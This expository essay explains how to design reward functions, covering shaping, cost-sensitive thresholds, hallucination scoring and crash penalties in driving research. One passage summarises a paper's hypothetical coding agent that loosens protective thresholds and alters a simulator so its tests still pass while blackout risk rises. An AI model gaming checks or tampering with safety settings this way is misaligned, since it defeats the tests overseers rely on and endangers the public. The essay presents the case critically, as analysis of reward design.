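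The opposite mistake is to count an outcome twice. Suppose a reward has one penalty for collisions and another for the car's repair costs. Both then penalize crash damage to the car, but only the first penalizes injury to a pedestrian. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other property, and repairs to the car itself. The designer can then delete the last part, since the repair penalty already covers it.

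### An outcome that arrives late

Users may care about an outcome that appears only after a task is over. Software that helps people decide correctly today can also leave them better or worse at deciding on their own. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained decision support for each of these outcomes and tested it in two experiments. Participants read about a fictitious person and chose which of two sets of exercises was better for that person. A simulated AI gave advice that was right about three-quarters of the time. The trained policy chose whether to show no advice, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation with an explanation that appeared only on request.

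The reward was *r* = (1 − λ)*p* + λ*d*, where *p* is whether the participant answered the current question correctly and *d* is whether they later answered a test question on the same concept correctly without help. Setting λ to 0 rewards immediate accuracy, and setting it to 1 rewards learning. The researchers first collected answers from 142 people who received the different kinds of help roughly at random. They credited each piece of help with the later test result and worked out the best policy from these records. They did this separately for people with a low and a high "need for cognition", a measure of how inclined someone is to think hard when they don't have to.

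The first experiment, with 316 participants, compared the two trained policies with the usual design, which always shows a recommendation and an explanation. The policy trained for accuracy produced more correct answers than the usual design, both for people with a high need for cognition and for people with a low one. The high group got 75% right with it, compared with 59% for people alone and 71.4% for the AI alone. The policy trained for learning had much less effect. The low group learned more from it than from the accuracy policy, but neither group learned significantly more from it than from the usual design.

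The second experiment had 964 participants and compared six kinds of support. The accuracy policy again beat the usual design on accuracy. In both groups, people learned no more with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy. A policy trained with λ = 0.5 did about as well on each outcome as the policy trained for that outcome alone, but this means little for learning, because people learned about equally well with all the policies. One simpler design always gave an explanation without a recommendation. People with a low need for cognition learned more with it than with the usual design, but it also led them to make more mistakes when the AI was wrong.

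Rewarding learning was therefore not enough to produce it reliably. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the signal was weak and that none of the four kinds of help taught dependably. The second experiment also gave participants 15 questions to learn from instead of 21.

The accuracy gain would probably be smaller in a real system, which could only estimate its own reliability. In the experiments, the researchers told the policy whether the AI's advice was correct on each question, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, and the policy often withheld the advice when it was wrong. Harvard's engineering school quotes Krzysztof Gajos, one of the researchers, as saying that "we can optimize for human happiness". The experiments don't support a claim that broad, because neither reward included enjoyment and the results for learning were weak.

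### Ends or methods

Late rewards make many tasks hard to learn. If a taxi earns its 50 points only when it reaches the station, the algorithm has little information about which of the several hundred earlier actions helped. Designers are then tempted to reward behaviour that usually leads to success, as a driving instructor praises a learner for checking the mirrors.

Knox and colleagues cite two standard textbooks, Russell and Norvig's on artificial intelligence and Sutton and Barto's on reinforcement learning, for the rule that designers should reward what they want to achieve rather than how they think the system should behave. Researchers often ignore this rule. Of the 19 papers on autonomous driving that they reviewed, 13 clearly rewarded ways of driving, and another 2 arguably did. The reward functions gave cars points for staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or passing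 other vehicles, or took points away for changing lanes.

These habits are usually good, but a reward for them still applies when they aren't. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a swerving driver. In one of the papers, the researchers admitted that their racing car failed to take the best line partly because its reward encouraged it to stay in the middle of the track. The count of 13 measures how common the practice is, but not how much worse the cars drove because of it.

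Saving fuel is a legitimate outcome to reward, even though a penalty for using fuel discourages accelerating out of danger. Knox and colleagues argue that people want to save fuel, so with the right weights, trading it against other outcomes can leave them better off. In contrast, a car that gives up safety to stay in the centre of its lane gains nothing that anyone wants for its own sake.

Extra reward for helpful behaviour is called reward shaping, and there is a way to add it without changing which policies are best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, have the designer give every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which says how promising the situation is. Each step then earns an extra

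*F*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where *s′* is the situation that follows and γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When γ is 1, the extra reward is simply the rise in potential.

Suppose the station is 10 km away and the potential is minus the number of kilometres left. Driving a kilometre closer earns a point, driving a kilometre away loses one, and circling the block earns nothing overall. Over a whole ride the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving the final potential minus the starting one, or 0 − (−10) = 10. Every route to the station earns the same 10 extra points, so the bonus can't change which route is best, but it does give the algorithm early feedback that the car is getting closer. If the bonus gave a point for each kilometre towards the station and took nothing away for driving back, it would reward the car for going round in circles.

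The guarantee requires every ride to end at the same potential, normally zero, even if it ends in a crash. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that a bonus of any other form will change the best policy in some environment. Their result concerns the best possible policy, which training may never find, and shaping of this kind preserves any faults in the original reward. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 driving papers closely and found that none separated the shaping from the reward for outcomes or discussed such a guarantee.

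### When the method matters

People sometimes care how a task is done. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, divide a long task into subtasks and use two rewards. The first depends on the previous subtask, the situation and the next subtask, so it can favour a certain order. The second depends on the subtask in progress, so it can score the same action differently at different stages. A household robot could earn points for clearing the table before it washes the floor, and lose points for rushing while it clears the table but not while it washes the floor. Qian and colleagues prove that this pair of rewards can express instructions that a single reward based on situation and action cannot. They report that agents they trained this way completed their tasks and followed people's instructions more closely.

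This fits the textbook rule if the designer keeps asking why the nurse does each thing. She reads the record first only so that she doesn't misjudge the message, so reading it is a means. She keeps the message from the patient's employer because the patient has a right to privacy, and protecting that privacy is an end in itself, even though it describes how she does the job.

Another argument for paying attention to method applies to very capable systems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* imagines a utility company that rewards a coding agent for having few power cuts and for passing simulation tests. Most of the cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down when a reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. There are fewer cuts, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The company could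 forbid both tricks once someone had thought of them, but the paper argues that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

Its main theorem makes strong assumptions. The designer fixes the reward in advance and bases it only on outcomes. The agent knows its environment and finds the policy that scores highest. The true value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, or about which outcomes the agent can bring about. A result counts as catastrophic if its average value falls below a threshold *V*. The paper sets *V* no higher than the value of acting with no knowledge, which is useless but mostly harmless. *V* is still above the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal with great skill, which is much lower.

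Under these assumptions, a reward that avoids catastrophe must contain at least

(1/*p*) × *D*(*V* ‖ *v*)

bits of information about what the designer truly wants. Here *p* is the best chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent has of bringing about any single outcome it aims for, and *v* is roughly the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are, and it grows as *v* approaches zero. Put roughly, *D* reflects how much information it takes to pick out one safe outcome. The factor 1/*p* is the number of safe outcomes the designer must pick out, because the agent will be unable to reach most of them.

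The bound depends heavily on the values of *V*, *v* and *p*. If *V* is 0.5 and *v* is 0.001, *D* is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the designer then needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is manageable. The paper reaches an impossible amount by supposing that specifying a single outcome could take terabytes. For the theorem to require that much, safe outcomes would have to be vastly rarer than one in a billion, and the paper does not measure how rare they are.

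The assumption that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help in judging another is also unrealistic. Anyone who knows that a blackout in one city is bad knows that a blackout in the next city is bad too. A second theorem gives each group of similar outcomes a single value, but it still assumes that knowing one group's value doesn't help in judging another's. A third theorem shows that an imperfect reward can do some good if the designer limits how hard the agent pursues it.

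The paper contrasts rewards for outcomes with rewards that score actions directly, such as a reward for imitating people, but it doesn't prove whether rewarding actions is safer. Rewarding actions also has a drawback, because a system that only copies people can't discover a cancer treatment that nobody knows. How much the designer should restrict the system's methods depends on what the system can do. The clinic's system can only sort messages or ring patients, which leaves little room for a strategy that nobody foresaw. An agent that can rewrite a power grid's software has far more room for one, and its designer has good reason to forbid it to touch the simulator, no matter how many power cuts that seems likely to prevent.

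## Weigh false alarms against missed cases

After choosing the outcomes, the designer must set their weights in the reward. The simplest case is a yes-or-no decision, such as whether the clinic's system sends a message to the doctor or leaves it in the queue.

### From a cost table to a threshold

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, lays out such decisions as a table, with a row for each action and a column for each true state of affairs. If correct decisions cost nothing, the clinic's table is:

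| | The message is urgent | The message is routine |
|---|---|---|
| Send it to the doctor | 0 | *C*_FP |
| Leave it in the queue | *C*_FN | 0 |

*C*_FP is the cost of a false positive (a false alarm) and *C*_FN the cost of a false negative (a miss). Let *p* be the probability that the message is urgent. Sending it on has an average cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP, and leaving it has an average cost of *p* × *C*_FN. Sending is cheaper when the first figure is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

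*p* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other, so the designer can measure both in dollars, minutes or false alarms. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so the doctor should see many messages that are almost certainly routine.

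The harm from a false alarm or a missed case can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of a bank checking card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20, because it annoys the customer. If the bank approves a payment, it loses the whole amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of the amount if it is legitimate. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 40%, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%.

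The zeros in the clinic's table need care, because the doctor spends time on urgent messages too. They are harmless if *C*_FN means how much worse it is to queue an urgent message than to send it on. Elkan shows the problem in a well-known set of German credit data. Its cost table assigns 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, 5 to lending to one who defaults, and 0 to correct decisions. Elkan objects that a refusal leaves the bank's money where it was, whoever the customer is, so the two entries for refusing must be equal. Suppose the bank refuses one good customer and one bad one, and lends to one of each. It loses 5 on the bad loan and earns 1 on the good one, for a net loss of 4. Four good loans would have earned it 4. The real difference between these outcomes is 8, but the table gives 6.

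The faulty table still gives the right threshold for refusal, a 1/6 chance of default, because only the differences within a column affect a decision. Its totals are misleading when someone compares different groups of customers. The clinic can therefore use its table to compare two models on the same messages, but not to compare a quiet month with a busy one.

Many teams never choose a ratio because their software has a default. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a documentation page for the popular programming library scikit-learn, explains that the default threshold is 50% and that this is "most likely not optimal for the task at hand". At the clinic, the default would treat a missed emergency as no worse than a false alarm that wastes a few minutes.

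A team can also change the ratio by accident when it balances its training data. Because urgent messages are rare, the team might train on a set where half are urgent. Elkan gives a formula for converting the model's probabilities back to real conditions. If 2% of real messages are urgent, a message that the model rates at 50% has a 2% chance of being urgent. A 50% threshold on this model therefore treats one miss as equal to 49 false alarms. Elkan recommends training on the data without rebalancing it, then applying the threshold to the model's probabilities.

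This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the messages it rates at 2% turn out to be urgent. Some models rank cases well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. For one such type, Elkan advises finding the best threshold by experiment.

### Two models at the clinic

Suppose the clinic tries two models on the same 1,000 messages, 20 of which are urgent.

| | Urgent messages caught | Urgent messages missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
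|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16 | 4 | 30 | 35% | 80% |
| Model B | 19 | 1 | 130 | 13% | 95% |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are urgent, and recall is the share of urgent messages that the model flags. Google PAIR warns that improving one tends to worsen the other and tells teams to test the balance with users. Some users trust a system more when it also shows doubtful results, and others trust it less.

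Neither precision nor recall reflects a judgement about how much harm each kind of mistake does. Model A has better precision and model B has better recall, so the clinic still doesn't know which to buy. Combining the two measures into an F1 score, a common average, doesn't help. A scores 0.48 and B scores 0.22, and those scores would be the same even if every miss killed a patient.

If the two kinds of mistake count equally, A's total is 4 + 30 = 34 and B's is 1 + 130 = 131. A program that flags nothing makes 20 mistakes, fewer than either. It also classifies 98% of the messages correctly, so accuracy is a poor guide when the important cases are rare. Elkan describes a standard algorithm that often simplifies its model until the model puts every case in the common category.

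If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the totals are:

- Model A: 4 × 50 + 30 = 230
- Model B: 1 × 50 + 130 = 180
- Flagging nothing: 20 × 50 = 1,000
- Sending everything to the doctor: 980

Model B is now the best choice. Compared with A, it catches 3 more urgent messages and raises 100 more false alarms, so it is better whenever a miss is more than 100/3, or about 33, times as bad as a false alarm. Flagging nothing is best if that ratio is below about 1.9, and sending everything is best if it is above 850. The clinic only needs to know which of these ranges its ratio falls in.

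A and B could be the same model with two different thresholds. If they are different models that report probabilities, the clinic should set both to the threshold that matches how it weighs false alarms against missed cases before comparing them. Otherwise it may reject the better model only because its threshold was wrong.

### Net benefit

Medical researchers do the same sum in a different form, called decision curve analysis, which *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* traces to a 2006 paper by Vickers and Elkin. They start from the threshold probability *p*_t, the lowest chance of disease at which a doctor or patient would choose to intervene. For a model tested on *n* people, with TP true positives (hits) and FP false positives,

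net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*_t/(1 − *p*_t).

The last fraction is the odds at the threshold, which equal *C*_FP/*C*_FN. It expresses false alarms in units of hits. At the clinic, if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, 50 false alarms cancel out one hit. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 messages.

| Threshold | False alarms equal to one miss | Flag nothing | Model A | Model B | Send everything |
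|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | −14 | −111 | −960 |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | 12.7 | 4.6 | −88.9 |
| About 2% | 50 | 0 | 15.4 | 16.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0 | 16.0 | 18.9 | 19.0 |

At the 2% threshold, B beats A by 1, so choosing B is worth as much as catching one more urgent message in every 1,000 with no extra false alarms. The harm totals agree, since they differ by 230 − 180 = 50, the harm assigned to one miss. A decision curve plots these figures across the range of reasonable thresholds.

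The usual measures of a medical model's performance aren't always enough for a doctor to decide whether to use it. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on confidence intervals for net benefit, describes two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One was better at separating men with cancer from men without it, scoring 0.67 against the other's 0.61 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, but it was also somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't tell from these facts alone whether to use it, because that also depends on how bad an unnecessary biopsy is compared with a missed cancer.

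In *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) list the method's lack of need for outside data on costs or preferences as an advantage. Drawing the curves requires no such data, but when they cross, someone still has to make a value judgement by picking a threshold in order to choose a model.

### Asking for the ratio

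Few clinicians could say offhand how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Using the definition of the threshold, the designer can ask an easier question, which is how many messages the doctor would open to find one that is urgent. If she says 51 at most, she accepts 50 false alarms for one hit, so her ratio is 50. The designer can then ask for the lowest chance of urgency at which she would want the system to interrupt her. If she says 10%, the implied ratio is only 9. Her values probably haven't changed between the two questions, so the designer should go through some real messages with her before using either number.

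People will also disagree with one another, since false alarms take up the doctor's time while misses harm the patients' health. A doctor alone on a holiday weekend can handle fewer interruptions than one with two colleagues. One person may picture a miss as a rash that waits until Thursday and another as a heart attack, and a single average penalty suits neither case (the next section deals with rare catastrophes). The clinic's records can help settle disagreements about facts, such as how often a delay harms anyone.

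A sensitivity analysis shows whether the remaining disagreement matters. The designer repeats the calculation for every ratio that people gave and checks whether the best choice changes. If the ratios run from 40 to 200, B is better at all of them, so people don't need to agree on a number. If they run from 10 to 100, the choice depends on whose ratio the clinic uses. At 10, A is better, with a total harm of 70 compared with 140 for B. At 100, B is better, with a total harm of 230 compared with 430 for A.

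The result of averaging people's preferences depends on what the designer averages. Suppose the doctor's ratio is 10 and a patient's is 100. The average ratio is 55, which favours B. Their thresholds are 9.1% and 1.0%, and the average threshold is 5.0%, which corresponds to a ratio of about 19 and favours A. Either calculation would look neutral in a report. It is more honest to show the person responsible for the clinic that the choice changes at a ratio of 33, and whose ratios are above or below it.

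The counts are uncertain too. If B had caught 18 urgent messages instead of 19, the choice would change at a ratio of 50 instead of 33. A single message could therefore affect the choice as much as a serious difference in values, so the clinic should test the models on several months of messages before it debates the ratio.

### When a language model should answer

The nurse can also ring the patient. Suppose a call is half as bad as a false alarm and always settles whether the message is urgent, and a miss is still 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Ringing then does the least expected harm when the chance of urgency is between 1% and 50%. Below 1% it is better to queue the message, and above 50% it is better to send it on. A person who can delay a decision therefore needs two thresholds, with the doubtful cases between them.

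A language model can reply "I don't know", but it often states something false with confidence instead, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain that a model first learns to predict text, and some facts follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect a model at this stage to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no mistakes. Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but they argue that the usual tests discourage such admissions, because developers choose and tune their models to do well on them.

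Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so any guess that might be right scores better on average than "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. This scoring doesn't penalize wrong answers (false alarms), so the confidence threshold for answering is zero.

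Kalai and colleagues propose taking away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence that the test's designer wants a model to have before it answers. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. An error costs 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at *t* = 0.75 (their 2025 preprint misprints this as 2) and 9 points at *t* = 0.9. The clinic's formula gives the same result. A wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*), holding back a right answer forgoes 1 point, and the first divided by the sum of the two is *t*.

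Exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have used similar penalties, and researchers have long tried them on language models. Kalai and colleagues suggest also stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess freely when there is no penalty for errors and hold back when the penalty is large. Without that information, no single model can do best under every penalty unless it is always right. They also suggest putting the penalties into the main tests that developers compete on, because a separate hallucination test has little effect when dozens of other tests reward guessing.

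### The evidence that scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user could get 3 or 4 and a fair one with factual errors could get 5 or 6, so it may also reward guessing.

OpenAI's figures for two of its models show how accuracy alone can be misleading. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. o4-mini was slightly more accurate but made almost three times as many errors. If a correct answer earns one point, an error loses one and declining scores zero, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4, so both would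 have done better by declining every question. The newer model scores higher whenever the penalty for an error is more than about 0.04 points, so even slight concern about errors favors it.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the scoring affects which improvements look worthwhile. They gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four models, with and without a simple check in which a model answers twice and declines if it finds the two answers inconsistent. The table gives average scores without and with the check.

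| | Accuracy | Error costs 1, model not told | Error costs 1, model told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced every model's errors but also its accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy has a reason to leave it out. When each error lost a point, the check raised every model's score. It did so even when the models hadn't been told about the penalty, which suggests that the penalty is the main thing that makes the check attractive. Telling the models about the penalty also helped, by letting them adjust to it. Without any check, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when it was told.

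Scores were also slightly higher with the check when the models were told that errors carried no penalty. But in that case the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined, so this result is weak evidence about abstaining. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they were still answering far too often.

The experiment shows that scoring by accuracy penalises a technique that reduces errors. It doesn't show whether developers would adopt the technique if the tests changed, or how much of today's hallucination comes from the tests. OpenAI writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The incentive argument is strong because it follows from arithmetic, but the size of the incentive's effect on real models hasn't been measured.

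### Objections to the penalty

Someone still has to choose *t*. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does in practice, and that this harm varies too much between users and uses to build into a general test. They accept thresholds that are somewhat arbitrary, or even random, as long as the question includes them. That is reasonable for a test, because testers can try several values and check whether the model adapts. But a designer training a medical assistant can't pick the penalty at random, because the choice will affect patients.

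People also rarely state a confidence threshold when they question a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary tests, which don't mention penalties, are closer to real use in this respect. A model that adjusts to a stated penalty may still misjudge the stakes when nobody states one. It would have to infer that a mistake about a lift's capacity is worse than a mistake about an acronym, and that overstating the capacity is worse than understating it.

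The categories right, wrong and "I don't know" are also crude. A biography might contain forty true statements and one false one. A model can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge these limits but argue that three categories are better than just right and wrong.

The calculation also assumes that the model's confidence is accurate. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a poorly calibrated model isn't really abstaining below the threshold, however often it abstains. If a model is 90% confident in answers that are right half the time, a penalty of 3 won't stop it from giving them. The paper therefore recommends that tests report calibration alongside the score.

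### Tests and training in 2026

Some tests now count abstaining separately. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* lists AA-Omniscience and FACTS among them. According to the paper, other well-known evaluations measure calibration or abstention but don't make "I don't know" a separately scored choice on a leaderboard. Several training methods already give different rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but the paper notes that evaluations of these methods still use right-or-wrong scoring.

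A fixed penalty during training teaches the model to accept the same risk of error on every question. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, whether the question is from a pub quiz or about a child's dose of paracetamol. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) criticizes earlier work for this and trains models to follow a confidence target that the user states in the prompt. Adding targets to the prompt may not be enough on its own, as the paper says an earlier attempt of this kind failed to teach a model to behave differently at different targets.

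Another approach is to train the model to report its confidence and let someone else apply the threshold. The reward can use the Brier score as a penalty. This is the squared difference between the reported confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the model's true chance of being right is *p* and it reports *c*, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*². This is smallest when *c* = *p*, so the model does best by reporting its true chance. A model that is right 70% of the time has an average penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70% confidence and 0.30 if it reports 100%.

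A model can be well calibrated on average without helping the user decide which answers to trust. If it gets 60% of its answers right, it could state 60% confidence every time and look perfectly calibrated. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) therefore also measures how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same, and checks whether the ratio of right answers to hallucinations improves as the threshold rises. Developers can also try to encourage abstention without retraining the model. *I-CALM* (2026) tries this by adding short statements about truthfulness and humility to the model's instructions.

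Having the model report its confidence and leave the decision to the user restores Jeffrey's division of labour between the expert and the person who decides. With a confidence target, the user specifies the stakes first and the model decides. The user has to provide a number in both cases, and most users won't, so the developer has to choose one default for everyone.

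## Weigh rare severe harm against everyday benefit

The clinic's system makes one decision about each message, while an automated taxi makes thousands on every ride. Most of the taxi's decisions gain or lose a few seconds, but very occasionally one kills somebody, and the designer has to weigh both outcomes in the same reward function.

### How rewards add up over a ride

The influence of a reward term depends on its weight and on how often the agent receives it. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) trained a simulated car to get through a roundabout. The car earned points for its speed ten times a second, up to 5 points each time at 5 metres a second, and lost 10 points for a collision. At 5 metres a second, it earned enough in a fifth of a second to offset a collision. Knox and colleagues estimate that a complete drive of 125 metres returns 1,225 points, a drive that ends in a crash halfway returns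 601.5, and staying parked until the time runs out returns −50.

The designer could instead reward the share of the route that the car covers, which adds up to 1 over any complete ride, however long it takes. Knox and colleagues object that a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway would score the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though they would prefer the cancellations.

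A crash's effect on the score also depends on whether it ends the run. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, 2026), a collision with another vehicle ends a simulated car's run if the collision weight is 0.5 or more, so the car also loses any reward it could have earned afterwards. If most of the remaining rewards are penalties, ending the run improves the score. Suppose the taxi loses a point a minute, faces an hour in a traffic jam and would lose 50 points for a crash that ends the run. Waiting out the jam would lose it 60 points, so it scores better by crashing at once.

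Many designers also make later rewards count for less. In most of the reward functions that Knox and colleagues studied closely, each step counts for 1% less than the one before. At ten steps a second, a crash ten seconds away counts for 37% of a crash now, which makes it more attractive to gain time now at the risk of a crash later. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (2026) divides the collision penalty by the number of steps ahead, on the grounds that crashes deeper in a simulation are less likely. That is a reason to give those crashes a lower probability but keep the penalty the same, since a crash does as much harm at the tenth step as at the first.

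### The indifference point

Because of these effects, the size of a crash penalty says little by itself. A better check is to work out the risk at which driving scores exactly as well as not driving. Suppose the taxi's return over a whole trip is 10 if it arrives safely, 0 if it stays parked and −50 if it crashes. If it arrives safely with probability *p*, the average return for driving is

10*p* − 50(1 − *p*),

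which is zero when *p* = 5/6. This is the reward's indifference point. At any higher success rate driving scores better than parking, so the reward tolerates up to one crash in six trips. With other numbers, the formula is

*p* = (*G*_parked − *G*_crash) / (*G*_success − *G*_crash),

where each *G* is the return for that result.

The designer can also start from an acceptable crash rate and work out the penalty. Suppose the taxi company will accept at most one crash in 100,000 trips. The other 99,999 trips earn 999,990 points, so the penalty for a crash has to be about a million points, which is 20,000 times the original penalty of 50.

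The score for staying parked also affects the result. If the designer takes off 5 points for leaving a passenger stranded, the indifference point with the 50-point crash penalty falls from 5/6 to 3/4, or one crash in four trips. The designer added this deduction to get the car moving, but it also loosens the safety standard.

An indifference point marks the worst driving that would still score better than not driving at all. It does not predict how the car will drive. Each crash the car avoids is worth 60 points in this example, so training still pushes towards safer driving.

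### The risk in published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues applied this test to driving papers from their review. The review covered 19 driving papers, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They arbitrarily chose 10 to study closely, usually with help from the researchers who wrote them, and left out one of the 10 because its car apparently couldn't crash. For each of the other nine, they estimated the return for a successful drive, a drive that goes well until a crash halfway, and a car that never moves.

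Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher than staying parked. These seven have no indifference point, because driving scores higher than parking even if every trip ends in a crash.

The other two do have one. Isele and colleagues (2018) trained a car to cross junctions, with 1 point for getting across, 10 off for a collision and 0.01 off for every fifth of a second. The estimated returns are 0.8 for success, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for waiting out the time limit, so the indifference point is 9.1/10.9, or 0.83. LeTS-Drive (2019), a system for driving through crowds, has a larger penalty that rises with speed, and its indifference point is 0.96. (The appendix prints its crash return as −515.71, but the formula gives about −2,342, which does lead to 0.96.)

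To compare these figures with human driving, Knox and colleagues convert them to distance:

kilometres per collision = (*p*/(1 − *p*) + 0.5) × length of a successful trip.

The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the number of successful trips for each crash, and the 0.5 is the half-trip before the crash. If the taxi's trips are 10 km long, an indifference point of 5/6 means (5 + 0.5) × 10 = 55 km per collision. The junction reward breaks even at 0.11 km per collision and LeTS-Drive's at 1.02 km. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American's. Even under LeTS-Drive's, the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as that driver and still break even.

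The exact factor is uncertain. The figure for drunk teenagers is an estimate, and Knox and colleagues had to guess some trip lengths. LeTS-Drive's test routes were about 40 metres long and each covered a single junction or bend, which is the hardest part of a journey. If the car met one such place per kilometre and never crashed elsewhere, its break-even point would be about 26 km per collision, still about 80 times the drunk teenager's crash rate. One of the nine papers also describes a racing game, where safety on real roads is irrelevant. Even so, a reward that scores a guaranteed crash above staying parked is faulty, and Knox and colleagues judged, without calculating it, that a similar proportion of the nine papers outside their close study had the same fault.

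More recent work still contains small penalties. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and takes off 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If staying parked scores 0 and nothing else counts, driving breaks even when the car arrives on three trips in eight and hits someone on the other five. The title indicates that the paper is about controlling rare risks, so these two numbers aren't enough to judge the whole system. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), the designers made the collision penalty large so that avoiding collisions would dominate every other objective. Calculating the break-even point for that reward function would show whether the penalty is large enough.

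### Can a car learn under a large penalty?

People usually defend small penalties by arguing that large ones stop a car from learning to drive. Suppose a half-trained taxi crashes on one trip in ten. With a 50-point penalty, its average return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it keeps driving and can improve. With a million-point penalty, its average return is about −100,000. Parking is better than that, so the algorithm learns to keep the car parked, and the car never gets the practice it needs.

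Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or add reward shaping openly and with care. They also point out that the penalty needed to discourage crashes without discouraging driving depends on how well the car currently drives. The true reward describes the task, so it shouldn't change with the car's skill. They suggest setting the true penalty first, then training with a much smaller one and gradually raising it to the true value.

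This seems right in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not test it and list a demonstration as future work. The last stage would be difficult. A car that crashes once in 100,000 trips will complete 1,000 training trips without a crash about 99% of the time, and the algorithm will then learn nothing about crashes. When a crash occurs, it lowers the average for those 1,000 trips by about 1,000 points, far more than any difference in driving time would. The designer would probably need to simulate dangerous situations far more often than they occur and adjust the calculations to account for this.

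Some designers still choose weights by trial and error. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) reports tuning them over repeated training runs, with collision avoidance as the first priority. An order of priority is useful, but no one can tell from it how many crashes the final weights allow.

### Putting a price on harm

If the designer expresses every outcome in money, the terms need no further weights. Knox and colleagues propose a reward equal to the change in expected net profit, summed over everyone the drive affects. For outcomes without a market price, the designer would estimate how much people are willing to pay for them.

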